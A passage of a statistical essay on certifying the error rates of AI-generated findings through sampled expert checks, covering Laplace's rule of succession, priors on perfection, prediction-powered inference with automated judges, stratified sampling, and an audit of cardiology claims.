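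To extend a bound to future output, the user has to assume that the process stays the same, including the model version, its instructions and settings, the tools and documents it can use, and the mix of subjects and difficulty. A product name isn't enough to identify the version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT users received an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August while Codex users still had the July version under the same name. The update also added a slider for how much effort the model puts into a response, so two users of the same version may be sampling different processes.

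Any filter between the model and the user must also stay the same. As Kwon points out, a producer can lower the error rate by deleting doubtful claims, without improving the model. The error rate for the remaining claims doesn't measure how many correct findings the filter removed.

Selection is a particular problem with the OpenAI manuscripts. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the release leaves out the problems the model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. The article also reports that several mathematicians suspect the model chose some of the problems itself. A mathematician who gives the same model her own problem therefore can't assume that the error rate of the 722 manuscripts applies.

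Even if the process that wrote the list is stable, grouped errors become a problem again when the user draws conclusions about that process. Sampling claims individually protects only conclusions about the list itself. If the AI system extracted all 50,000 claims on one day from one copy of a database, they all depend on the quality of that copy. The user then has only one observation for predicting other days, however many claims an expert checks.

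The reliable way to cover new output is to sample it. *Continuous inspection plans* do this for findings that arrive one at a time. For weekly batches, certifying an error rate below 1% each week takes 299 clean checks a week, or about 15,500 a year. That is three-quarters of a person-year of work if each check takes five minutes, and 73 person-years if each takes eight hours. Six checks a week are too few to certify anything useful, but they have a 98% chance of finding at least one error in a week when half the findings are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, there is a 74% chance that the six checks find no errors.

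When new findings are added to a list that has already been checked, only the additions need a new sample. Suppose a user has shown with 95% confidence that at most 1% of 9,000 findings are wrong, and then adds 1,000 findings from a new model. If the user checks 59 of the additions at random and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the additions are wrong. The combined list then has at most about 90 + 50 = 140 errors, or 1.4%. The confidence in this total is at least 90%, because each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being false.

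A small new sample may also show that the old system is of little use for the new task. *CS-WCP* (2026) studied language models that judge answers and may return both possible verdicts when the result is uncertain. With settings from the original task, the reliability guarantee failed in 128 transfers to a new task. With a method tuned on 60 labelled examples from the new task, it failed in only 11. But that method returned an average of 1.92 verdicts, so it usually returned both.

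## How likely is it that a body of findings contains no error at all?

If random checks of 60 manuscripts from a list of 722 find no errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 33 of the 722 are wrong, but the same result is very weak evidence that none is wrong. OpenAI's release is known to have contained errors, so the examples below use a hypothetical second collection of 722 manuscripts that nobody has read yet.

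### Catching a single error

If exactly one of N findings is wrong, a random sample of n findings includes it with probability n/N. A 95% chance of catching it therefore requires checking 95% of the list, which is 686 checks for 722 manuscripts.

| Wrong manuscripts among the 722 | Checks for a 95% chance of drawing at least one | Share of the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | 60 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 186 | 26% |
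| 3 | 456 | 63% |
| 2 | 561 | 78% |
| 1 | 686 | 95% |

Sampling saves almost no work for someone who wants to rule out every error. A reader who has done 686 checks has 36 left and would presumably do those too. The rule of about 3N/D checks, where D is the number of tolerable errors, is undefined when D is zero.

### Laplace's rule of succession

If 60 checks find no errors, the probability that the whole list is correct depends on a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible number of errors before any checking. The simplest prior treats every number of errors from 0 to N as equally likely.

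Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, gives a short derivation of the answer. Under this prior, the probability that all N findings are right is 1/(N + 1). Every number of errors in the sample, from 0 to n, is also equally likely, so the probability of a clean sample is 1/(n + 1). If the whole list is right, the sample is always clean, so we can simply divide:

$$P(\text{all } N \text{ right} \mid n \text{ clean checks}) = \frac{1/(N+1)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{n+1}{N+1}$$

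For 60 clean checks out of 722, the probability of no errors at all is 61/723, or 8.4%. Getting to 95% takes 686 clean checks, the same number as before. Sixty clean checks are much more informative about the error rate. With the same prior, they give a probability of about 95% that at most 33 manuscripts are wrong.

If only one finding is left unchecked, N is n + 1, and the formula becomes (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is Laplace's *rule of succession*, which gives the probability that the next finding is right after n clean checks, whatever the length of the list. After 60 clean checks, the probability is 61/62, or 98.4%, for each unread manuscript.

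Each of the 662 unread manuscripts is 98.4% likely to be correct, but the chance that all of them are correct is only 8.4%. If the manuscripts were independent, that chance would be far lower, about one in 50,000. They aren't independent under this prior, because each correct manuscript is evidence that the rest are correct too.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one, based only on the number of past sunrises. As Zabell points out, Laplace added at once that the odds are far higher for anyone who understands what causes day and night, but people have ridiculed him for the figure ever since.

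### Broad's objection

By the same rule, the probability that the sun will rise every day for the *next* 5,000 years is only about 50%. The general formula for k further cases is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which falls towards zero as k grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes a similar example from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan in 1847. If 100 cases have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest going the same way.

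Broad (1918), in *On the Relation between Induction and Probability*, used this as an objection to the whole approach. He derived that if m counters drawn from a bag of n are all white, the probability that the whole bag is white is (m + 1)/(n + 1). (Zabell found that two Swiss mathematicians, Prevost and L'Huilier, had published this analysis in 1799.) For a law such as "all crows are black", n is the number of crows that have ever lived or will live, and m is the much smaller number that people have observed. The law therefore stays very improbable even after people have seen many black crows.

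Broad also showed that an unfair selection makes matters worse. Suppose referees can only read 700 of the 722 manuscripts and draw their 60 from those. The other 22 never had a chance of selection, so the checks provide no information about them. The probability that all 722 are right is then

$$\frac{61}{701} \times \frac{1}{23} \approx 0.4\%$$

which is about a twentieth of the 8.4% for a fair draw.

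In a later discussion of rare exceptions, Broad (1944) let the number of draws and the size of the bag grow together. The chance of missing the exceptions then depends on the ratio of draws to counters, so a huge number of draws doesn't help if the bag is equally large. Someone who draws as many times as there are counters, putting each one back, will miss a single black counter about 37% of the time.

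### Starting with some belief in perfection

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, thought Broad had found a real fault in the prior. Senn (2009), in *Comment*, quotes a 1934 letter in which Jeffreys complained that the equal-likelihood assumption sometimes gives answers "quite contrary to general belief". To fix this, he gave the general law its own lump of probability before seeing any data. According to Wagenmakers and colleagues, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane was the first to publish a concrete rule of this kind, in 1932.

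For a very large body of findings, suppose the probability of "no errors" starts at one half, and the other half is spread evenly over all error rates. If there are no errors, a clean sample is certain. If the error rate could be anything, a clean sample has probability 1/(n + 1). Each run of n clean checks therefore multiplies the odds on perfection by n + 1, and the probability of perfection becomes

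$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

This is the same fraction as Laplace's, but now it gives the probability that *every* finding is right, not just the next one. After 60 clean checks it is 98.4%. The probability that the next finding is wrong is then 1/62², or about one in 3,800, instead of 1/62.

*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) notes that any starting weight other than one half leads to the same general pattern, with the probability rising towards 1 as clean checks accumulate. The table shows how far it has risen after 60 clean checks on a list of 722, with the rest of the starting weight spread evenly over 1 to 722 errors.

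| Probability of no errors before checking | After 60 clean checks | After 300 clean checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14% (every number equally likely) | 8.4% | 42% |
| 1% | 40% | 84% |
| 10% | 88% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

The same 60 verdicts can therefore support a probability of 8% or 98%, depending on a number the reader chose beforehand. Jeffreys struggled with that choice. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) reports that he gave equal weight to the two extremes, "all right" and "all wrong", and thought a quarter for each was not unreasonable but a little low. It describes his discussion as not entirely convincing. With a quarter on each, 60 clean checks from 722 findings give a 97% probability that all the findings are right.

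### The alternative to perfection matters too

These high figures depend on the unrealistic assumption that, if a collection has errors, every error count from 1 to 722 is equally likely. Under that assumption, an imperfect collection has a 50% chance of being more than half wrong. Sixty clean checks easily rule out such collections, which raises the probability of no errors. But an imperfect collection is more likely to have only a few errors, which 60 checks will usually miss.

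Wagenmakers and colleagues give a formula that allows for this. If the share of correct findings in an imperfect collection follows a beta distribution with parameters α and 1, the average share is α/(α + 1), and n checks that find no error multiply the odds that the collection is perfect by n/α + 1. The table assumes a very large body of findings with a 50% probability of being perfect before any checks.

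| Average error rate if the output is imperfect | Probability of no errors after 60 clean checks | Clean checks needed to reach 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (α = 1) | 98.4% | 18 |
| 5% (α = 19) | 81% | 342 |
| 1% (α = 99) | 62% | 1,782 |

So the better the AI system is known to be, the less a clean sample raises the probability that there are no errors. As an extreme case, suppose the system gets each manuscript right with a known probability of 99.9%, independently of the others. The probability that all 722 are right is then 49%, close to Jeffreys's and Haldane's starting point. After 60 clean checks, it rises only to 52% because, as Mood's result implies, the checks give no information about the 662 unread manuscripts.

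Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference* suggests that some statisticians are reluctant to give a general law its own probability because they are unfamiliar with the history. That explanation may be fair for laws of nature, since a single cause could make every crow black. It is harder to see what would make 722 separate proofs by a fallible system all correct. A program that had checked every proof might do so, and a reader could then reasonably start with a high probability that there are no errors. But the assurance would come from the program, and the sample would add little. Senn observes that Jeffreys in effect justified his premise by the need to reach the conclusion, which would be a poor basis for a certificate.

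### Why the prior matters most when no error has turned up

If the sample contains even one wrong finding, the probability that the whole body is free of error drops to zero, whatever it was before. The special weight Jeffreys gives to the two extremes, that every finding is right or that every finding is wrong, affects the answer only when the sample is all right or all wrong.

Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity in estimates of the error rate. They compared several symmetric beta distributions that statisticians use as priors to represent having no information. The uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely, while the others concentrate probability near 0% and 100%. A clean sample removes the concentration near 100% but leaves the one near zero, so the result depends on how much probability the prior placed near zero. In the example of 167 patients with no serious reactions,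 the 95% upper limit on the risk is 1.8% with the uniform prior, but other priors in the family can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. After only 10 patients, the limits range from 23.8% down to almost zero.

Winkler and colleagues concluded that these priors aren't really uninformative here. Each is symmetric, so it puts half its probability on a risk above 50%, and nobody believes a drug that radiologists give to patients is that risky. They preferred a prior based on the old drug, with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. With that prior, the upper limit after 167 clean cases is 0.11%, a sixteenth of what the rule of three gives.

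They advise being candid about what one knows and reporting the whole distribution instead of a single cautious bound. That makes sense for someone making their own decision, but it helps less when a producer of AI findings has to convince a sceptical buyer, because a buyer who rejects the producer's prior has no reason to accept the result.

### The predictive value of a pass

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, apply this reasoning to single documents written by AI, such as a summary for a digital library. A reviewer checks a few randomly chosen claims and passes the document if none of them is false. Bańka and Chudziak define the *predictive value of a pass* as the probability that a document that passes contains no false claims.

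A document has N claims, and the reviewer checks n. Before the check, the document is faultless with probability w. If it is faulty, it contains exactly D false claims. A faultless document always passes. A faulty one passes with probability q, which comes from the first section's formula for a clean sample. The value of a pass is then

$$\frac{w}{w + (1-w)\,q}$$

A document with 10 claims, two of them false, passes 5 random checks 22% of the time. If half of all documents are faultless and the other half are like this one, then out of 100 documents, 50 faultless and about 11 faulty ones pass, so a document that passes has a 50/61, or 0.82, probability of being faultless. The table shows how this probability changes when a longer document still has only two false claims.

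| Claims in the document | Faulty documents that pass 5 checks | Value of a pass after 5 checks | Checks needed for a value of 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 22% | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

Among documents with 80 claims, 94% pass, but a pass raises the probability that a document is faultless only from 0.50 to 0.53. Keeping that probability at 0.8 after a pass requires checking half the claims, however long the document is. If a faulty document contained only one false claim, it would require checking three-quarters of them.

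More checks help, but not by much when errors are few. For 80 claims with five false ones, going from 3 checks to 10 raises the value of a pass from 0.55 to 0.67. If 20% of the claims are false whatever the document's length, length matters far less. With five checks, the value of a pass is 0.82 for 10 claims and 0.76 for 80.

Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections of factual claims labelled by whether evidence supports them. They assembled 1,000 faultless and 1,000 faulty documents from these claims for each setting and simulated 20 reviews of each document. The results matched the formula closely. In FEVEROUS, the share of faulty documents that passed 5 checks rose from 0.220 for documents with 10 claims to 0.880 for those with 80.

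The match was almost inevitable because Bańka and Chudziak decided how many false claims each document contained, and the simulated reviewer used the dataset's labels and so never made a mistake. Any set of items labelled true or false in the same proportions would have given the same numbers. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but, as Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge, does not show how the method would perform on documents that an AI system actually wrote, with human reviewers and errors that come in groups.

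It is also doubtful that the starting probability should be one half for documents of every length. If a system gets each claim right 99% of the time, independently, 90% of its 10-claim documents are faultless, but only 45% of its 80-claim documents are. If five claims in a document are checked and found correct, the probability that the whole document is faultless rises to 95% for 10 claims and 47% for 80. The longer document is still less likely to be faultless, but mostly because it was less likely to be faultless before the checks.

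Adding true claims to a document also lowers its error rate. Two false claims are 20% of a 10-claim document and 2.5% of an 80-claim one. A reader who looks up a single claim is less likely to get a false one from the longer document, even though passing five checks is weaker evidence that the longer document has no false claims.

### When a user needs perfection

In Bańka and Chudziak's model, a user should accept a document that has passed if the value of the pass is at least

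$$\frac{L}{V+L}$$

where V is the benefit of using a faultless document and L is the loss from using a faulty one. If the loss is four times the benefit, the threshold is 0.8. If it is nineteen times the benefit, the threshold is 0.95. The model assigns the same loss to a document with one false claim as to one with fifty, so it fits users for whom a single error spoils everything.

A user may need every result to be correct when the results form a chain. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem in 100 steps, each an AI-written lemma that relies on the one before. If any lemma is wrong, the proof fails, though the theorem may still be true. With an error rate of 1% and independent errors, there is only a 37% chance that all 100 lemmas are right. Raising that chance to 95% requires an error rate of about 0.05%. Certifying that rate by sampling similar lemmas would take about 5,800 checks that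 find no errors, while checking every lemma in the chain takes only 100.

A single error also matters when someone is looking for it. If an AI system labels 10,000 files free of security holes and is wrong about one, an attacker who finds that file can get in.

A low error rate is enough when each finding is used on its own or when a later step catches mistakes. A developer who reproduces every bug report before fixing anything loses only some time on each false one. An average computed from 50,000 extracted facts will barely change if 50 of them are slightly wrong, though a misplaced decimal point in one very large figure could distort it.

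Many users need only a small part of a large collection to be free of errors. Suppose a mathematician wants to use one of the 722 manuscripts, and its proof relies on three others. After 60 clean checks, the upper bound on the number of wrong manuscripts is 33. If 33 are wrong, four manuscripts chosen at random have a 17% chance of including at least one of them. Referees would need 32 hours to read the mathematician's four, compared with 5,488 hours for a 95% chance of catching a single error anywhere in the collection.

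## Can automated checking reduce the number of expert checks?

An *automated judge* is a program or language model that checks every finding inexpensively. It misses some errors and flags some correct findings, so the share it flags is an unreliable estimate of the error rate. But if experts also check a random sample, the user can estimate how far off the judge is and correct for it. The corrected estimate is often more precise than one from the expert checks alone, so fewer expert checks are needed for the same precision. The reduction is usually modest, and it can be close to zero when errors are rare.

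### Correcting the judge with a sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for this. The judge first gives a verdict on the whole body of output. Experts then check a random sample, and the user subtracts the judge's average mistake in that sample from its overall average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{share flagged in the body} - (\text{share flagged in the sample} - \text{share wrong in the sample})$$

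Suppose a judge flags 2,300 of 10,000 findings, or 23%, and experts check 300 at random.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts find it wrong | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Experts find it correct | 12 | 228 | 240 |
| Total | 64 | 236 | 300 |

In the sample, the judge flags 21.3% of findings and the experts find 20% wrong, so the judge overstates the error rate by 1.3 percentage points. Subtracting this from the 23% that the judge flags in the whole body gives a corrected estimate of 21.7%. This is higher than the experts' 20% because the sample, by chance, has a smaller share of flagged findings than the whole body, and most flagged findings are wrong.

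The margin of error now depends on how often the judge and the experts disagree. If σ² is the variance of the difference between their verdicts, the 95% margin is 1.96σ/√n. The judge and the experts disagree on 20 of the 300 findings, which gives a margin of 2.9 points. With the experts' verdicts alone, the margin is 4.5 points, and reducing it to 2.9 would take about 720 expert checks.

The formula is older than AI, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator. It requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy, but the judge must be independent of the sample. A user who trains the judge on the 300 checked findings can't simply use the same 300 to correct it. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) presents a version for that case, which gives more precise results than setting aside part of the sample for training.

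The sample must also come from the body of findings that the user wants to judge. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used two AI judges to estimate what share of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult test images, have wrong labels. The corrected estimate ranged from 37% to 58%, depending on which of four other image sets supplied the judges' error rates. Human labels gave 36%.

### How much the judge adds

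If the judge is poor, subtracting its average mistake can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ. The estimate becomes the experts' figure plus λ times the share the judge flags in the body minus the share it flags in the sample. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight in the example is 0.78, which gives an estimate of 20% + 0.78 × 1.7%, or 21.3%, and reduces the margin to 2.7 points.

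With the best weight and a body of output much larger than the sample, the expert sample is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times its actual size, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example, ρ is 0.80, so 300 checks are worth about 820.

| Correlation with the experts | Gain | What 300 expert checks are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 330 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 400 |
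| 0.7 | 2.0 | 590 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 830 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 1,580 |

More judge verdicts can't raise the gain above this level. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no other unbiased method can do better with the same right-or-wrong verdicts. In practice the user has to estimate the weight from the expert sample, which adds uncertainty when the sample is small.

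### Why the gain can vanish when errors are rare

The squared correlation depends on the true error rate p, the judge's sensitivity s and false alarm rate f, and the share q of findings that it flags:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{p(1-p)(s-f)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

The table applies this to a judge that catches 90% of errors and raises false alarms on 5% of correct findings.

| True error rate | Agreement with experts | Correlation | What 300 expert checks are worth |
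| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 94% | 0.82 | 920 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.64 | 510 |
| 1% | 95% | 0.36 | 345 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.12 | 305 |

The judge is equally good in every row, but when errors are rare, most of its flags are false alarms, so the number of flags depends little on the number of errors. To double the value of the expert sample at an error rate of 0.1%, this judge would need a false alarm rate of about 0.07%.

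The agreement column barely changes, so agreement is a poor measure of a judge's value. If 1% of findings are wrong and a program flags 1% of them at random, it agrees with perfect experts 98% of the time and reports the right error rate on average. But its flags are unrelated to the errors, so they add no information to the experts' sample. Dorner and colleagues proved that such judges exist at every level of agreement from 50% up to, but not including, 100%.

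The margin above is also a problem for a user who wants to certify a low error rate, because it has the same fault as the plus-or-minus formula. If the judge and the experts agree on all 300 findings, the margin is zero, even though the judge could still be wrong about 1% of the full body of findings.

Suppose the automated judge flags 50 of 10,000 findings, and experts check all 50 and correct the wrong ones. The other 9,950 may still contain errors that the judge missed. Showing that fewer than 1% of the findings are still wrong takes about 300 random checks that find no errors, the same number as without a judge. The number falls only if the user has separate evidence that the judge rarely misses an error.

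### When the judge is no better than the system

A user evaluating the newest AI system may have no judge more accurate than the system itself. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is at most one half in this case, so the judge can at best halve the number of expert checks.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 findings and 100 are wrong. A judge that is no more accurate than the system makes at least 100 mistakes, counting both missed errors and false alarms. If it catches 60 errors, it misses 40, so it must raise at least 60 false alarms. If it catches all 100, it must raise at least 100. Either way, at least half of its flags are false. The most useful such judge catches every error and raises exactly one false alarm for each. The formula for ρ² then gives a gain of 2(1 − p), which is 1.8 in this example and approaches 2 as errors become rarer.

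The proof assumes that

- the experts check a uniform random sample;
- the verdicts are simply right or wrong;
- the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right;
- the user wants an unbiased estimate and has no model of which findings the judge handles well.

A similar limit applies under prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, the limit becomes 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could make the sample as informative as one up to four times as large. The limit can therefore be well above two when checking a finding is much easier than producing it, as it often is with formal proofs.

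It can also be far too optimistic. Suppose the judge is a weaker model that, on two-option questions, gets wrong every question the system gets wrong, and some others. It will approve all of the system's errors because it makes them too. Dorner and colleagues show that the gain is then at most 1.125.

They also measured the possible gains on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gain exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for experts comparing chatbot answers, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities on MMLU consistently increased the gain, and raised it slightly above two for one model that was 5% less accurate than the judge. The models are now old, but the proof depends only on how the judge compares with the system, not on how capable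 the judge is.

### Checking more where errors are likely

Sampling some kinds of findings more heavily can also make better use of experts' time. In *stratified sampling*, the user divides the findings into groups, or strata, before experts check any, and draws a random sample from each group. The user can group findings by the system's reported confidence, an automated judge's verdict, or whether two judges disagree.

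Suppose a system is highly confident in 8,000 of its 10,000 findings, of which 2% are wrong, and less confident in the other 2,000, of which 30% are wrong. Experts check 150 from each group and find 3 and 45 errors. The raw share is 48 out of 300, or 16%, but half of the checks went to a group that makes up only a fifth of the findings. Weighting each group by its true size gives the correct estimate:

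$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 7.6\%$$

The weighted estimate is unbiased even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, though proportional sampling has no benefit if the scores are unrelated to correctness.

| How the user draws 300 checks | High confidence | Low confidence | 95% margin | Worth in uniform random checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniformly from the whole list | about 240 | about 60 | 3.0 points | 300 |
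| In proportion to group size | 240 | 60 | 2.7 points | 365 |
| Equally from each group | 150 | 150 | 2.3 points | 500 |
| With the best split | 165 | 135 | 2.3 points | 510 |

The best split, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group checks in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. A group whose findings are almost all right therefore needs far fewer checks than a group of the same size whose findings are half wrong. The user doesn't know these standard deviations beforehand but can estimate them roughly from a small pilot sample.

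Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested such a two-stage design, with ten pilot checks per group, in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). Pooling the two rounds can bias the estimate because the pilot results determine where the later checks go. They therefore treat the pilot findings as known and use the second round to estimate only the remainder.

They also found that dividing the checks badly among groups can be worse than sampling uniformly at random. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where it was right 80.5% of the time. With 200 checks, a uniform random sample would have a typical error of about 2.8 percentage points. The typical error was 2.46 points under proportional sampling and 2.41 under the best split. It was 4.56 under an equal split, which put many checks on small groups and too few on the largest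 one. Proportional sampling with 200 checks was therefore about as accurate as a uniform sample of 250, while the equal split was only about as accurate as a uniform sample of 75.

A user can combine stratified sampling with an automated judge by correcting the judge separately in each stratum. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a stratified method for judges whose accuracy varies across the output. According to Dorner and colleagues, in evaluations of frontier models, even a stratified sample with a judge is rarely more informative than one twice as large without a judge.

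### Direct or judge-assisted auditing

Choi and colleagues also compared two ways of using expert time. In direct auditing, experts check the system's answers. In their judge-assisted method, experts check answers only to measure the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate, and the user then corrects the judge's flag count with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

In one experiment, eight models judged one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs of judge and system on each of two benchmarks. The result for each pair was the number of expert checks that direct auditing needs, divided by the number the judge-assisted method needs for the same precision.

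| | MMLU-Pro | MMMU-Pro (questions with images) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs where the judge saves expert checks | 6 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| A notable pair | GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, ratio 1.45 | – |
| Another | Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5, ratio 0.25 | – |

The two pairs in the table agree with the answer key at similar rates, 89% and 84%. But the second judge is much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so 100 expert checks used to measure it are worth only 25 direct checks.

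The other 50 of the 56 judges may still be useful. The judge-assisted method uses the experts' verdicts only to learn about the judge, while prediction-powered inference also uses them to measure the system directly. If experts measure the judge on a random sample, the gain from prediction-powered inference is exactly one more than the ratio for the judge-assisted method. Choi and colleagues' ratios assume an ideal mix of right and wrong answers, which can only raise them, so the gain is at most their ratio plus one. The 0.25 judge could therefore make 100 expert checks worth up to 125, and the best judge could make them worth up to 245. At most six pairs on MMLU-Pro, and none on MMMU-Pro, could have a gain above two, even though many of the judges were stronger than the systems they judged.

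Whether the judge-assisted method saves money also depends on the cost of the judge. At October 2026 prices, the method can be cheaper for six of the 56 pairs, if expert checks cost enough. The break-even cost per expert check is about $0.09 for the best pair and ranges from $0.34 to $21.55 for the other five. An expert who earns $60 an hour and needs five minutes per check costs $5 per check, which is above the break-even cost for five of the six pairs. For the remaining 50 pairs, the method is not cheaper at any expert wage.

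Choi and colleagues conclude that a judge is worth using when it separates right answers from wrong ones well and expert checks are expensive compared with judge verdicts. Otherwise, direct auditing is better. Their figures leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure the judge, which is considerable when errors are rare. The tests also used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the savings on proofs or summaries could be quite different.

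### Letting the model keep the easy items

The methods described so far estimate an error rate but don't lower it. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) introduced *probably approximately correct labelling*, in which experts replace the model's least certain answers until the remaining error rate is acceptable. A random sample shows where they can stop.

The user chooses a tolerable error rate, such as 5%, and a confidence level, such as 95%. The model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. Experts label a random sample. For each cut-off score, the user calculates an upper bound, at the chosen confidence level, on the share of all items that fall below the cut-off and have a wrong label. The user raises the cut-off until this bound exceeds the tolerable error rate, keeps the model's labels for items below that point, and has experts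 label the rest.

In the earlier example, a random sample of 300 would contain about five wrong findings from the high-confidence group. The 95% upper bound on such errors is 10.5/300, or 3.5% of all findings, so the system can keep that group. Including the low-confidence group would bring the total to 7.6%, so experts have to check all 2,000 findings in it. Including the sample, they check about 2,240 of the 10,000 findings. With a tolerance of 1%, the high-confidence group would fail too, and experts would have to check everything.

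Calculating this many bounds doesn't require a correction for repeated looks, because the remaining error can only grow as the model keeps more labels. The procedure therefore goes wrong only if the bound is too low at the first cut-off where the true error exceeds the tolerance. The chance of that is at most 5%.

Candès and colleagues ran the procedure 1,000 times on each of several datasets, with a 5% tolerance. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and an image classifier labelled the ImageNet images. The last column gives the error rate that 95% of the runs stayed below.

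| Dataset | Error if the model labels everything | Items without an expert label | Error with the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 14% | 4.1% |
| Headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 28% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 60% | 4.7% |

Trusting the model's own uncertainty scores would have been risky. When experts labelled only the items with uncertainty scores of at least 10%, the error rate was 10.1% for the headlines, 7.1% for misinformation and 3.0% for news articles.

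The savings depend mainly on how well the scores identify the model's mistakes. For news articles, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. A program that learned which model to use for each article, and how far to trust it, raised the saving to 42%.

The choice of bound matters too. For the text and image labels, Candès and colleagues used a betting method that doesn't rely on large-sample approximations. For protein structures, they used a bound based on the central limit theorem, and the 95th percentile of their structural error measure was 0.367, slightly above the tolerance of 0.36.

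As *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) notes, the guarantee applies to the dataset as a whole. It can be much weaker for the labels that come from the model. In the news data, these made up 14% of the total, so a 5% overall error rate would allow more than a third of them to be wrong. Someone who plans to use the model's labels separately needs to have a sample of them checked.

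## What have sampled checks of AI output found?

Experts still need to check a sample of the findings an automated judge has approved before anyone relies on them. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did this for medical claims in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, giving each claim a nearly equal chance of being selected. Audits of research reports, security flaws and mathematical solutions chose their findings in other ways, so their results are harder to generalize beyond the findings that experts read.

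### Cardiology claims that passed an automatic check

GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory, in three separate runs. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into single claims and compared them with passages from the guidelines. If GPT-4.1-mini refuted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer. Masimov and colleagues put every answer through this process four times, each time with a different way of retrieving the passages. In total, GPT-4.1-mini accepted 14,274 claims, which are the output considered here.

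Masimov and colleagues audited 300 accepted claims, 75 for each retrieval method, in two stages. GPT-5.4 acted as a second judge and disputed 11 of them. A practising internist then reviewed those 11, plus 89 drawn at random from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict.

| Second judge's verdict | Claims among the 300 | Checked by the internist | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed with acceptance | 289 | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |
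| Disputed it | 11 | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |

The internist found five wrong claims in 100, but disputed claims made up 11% of the checks and only 3.7% of the 300. Weighting each group by its true share gives

$$\frac{289}{300}\times\frac{2}{89} + \frac{11}{300}\times\frac{3}{11} \approx 3.2\%$$

or about 452 of the 14,274 claims. (Masimov and colleagues write that simple pooling would overstate the rate roughly threefold, but 5% is only 1.6 times 3.2%.)

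The reported 95% interval is 0.7% to 6.7%, or 95 to 963 claims. It comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the 100 verdicts and records how much the estimate varies. Like the plus-or-minus formula, the bootstrap is unreliable when errors are rare, and it gives an interval of 0% to 0% for a sample with no errors.

The Clopper–Pearson approach gives this weighted estimate a 95% upper bound of about 7%, or roughly 1,000 claims. A two-sided interval would extend to about 8%. Both figures assume that the 75 claims for each method were drawn at random and that the four methods accepted similar numbers of claims. The second assumption is plausible because each method flagged between 141 and 157 claims.

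All five errors were near misses. For example, one answer raised a recommendation from Class IIa to Class I, and two set a threshold for a fast atrial rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The internist found no invented clinical content.

### Where the cardiology errors were

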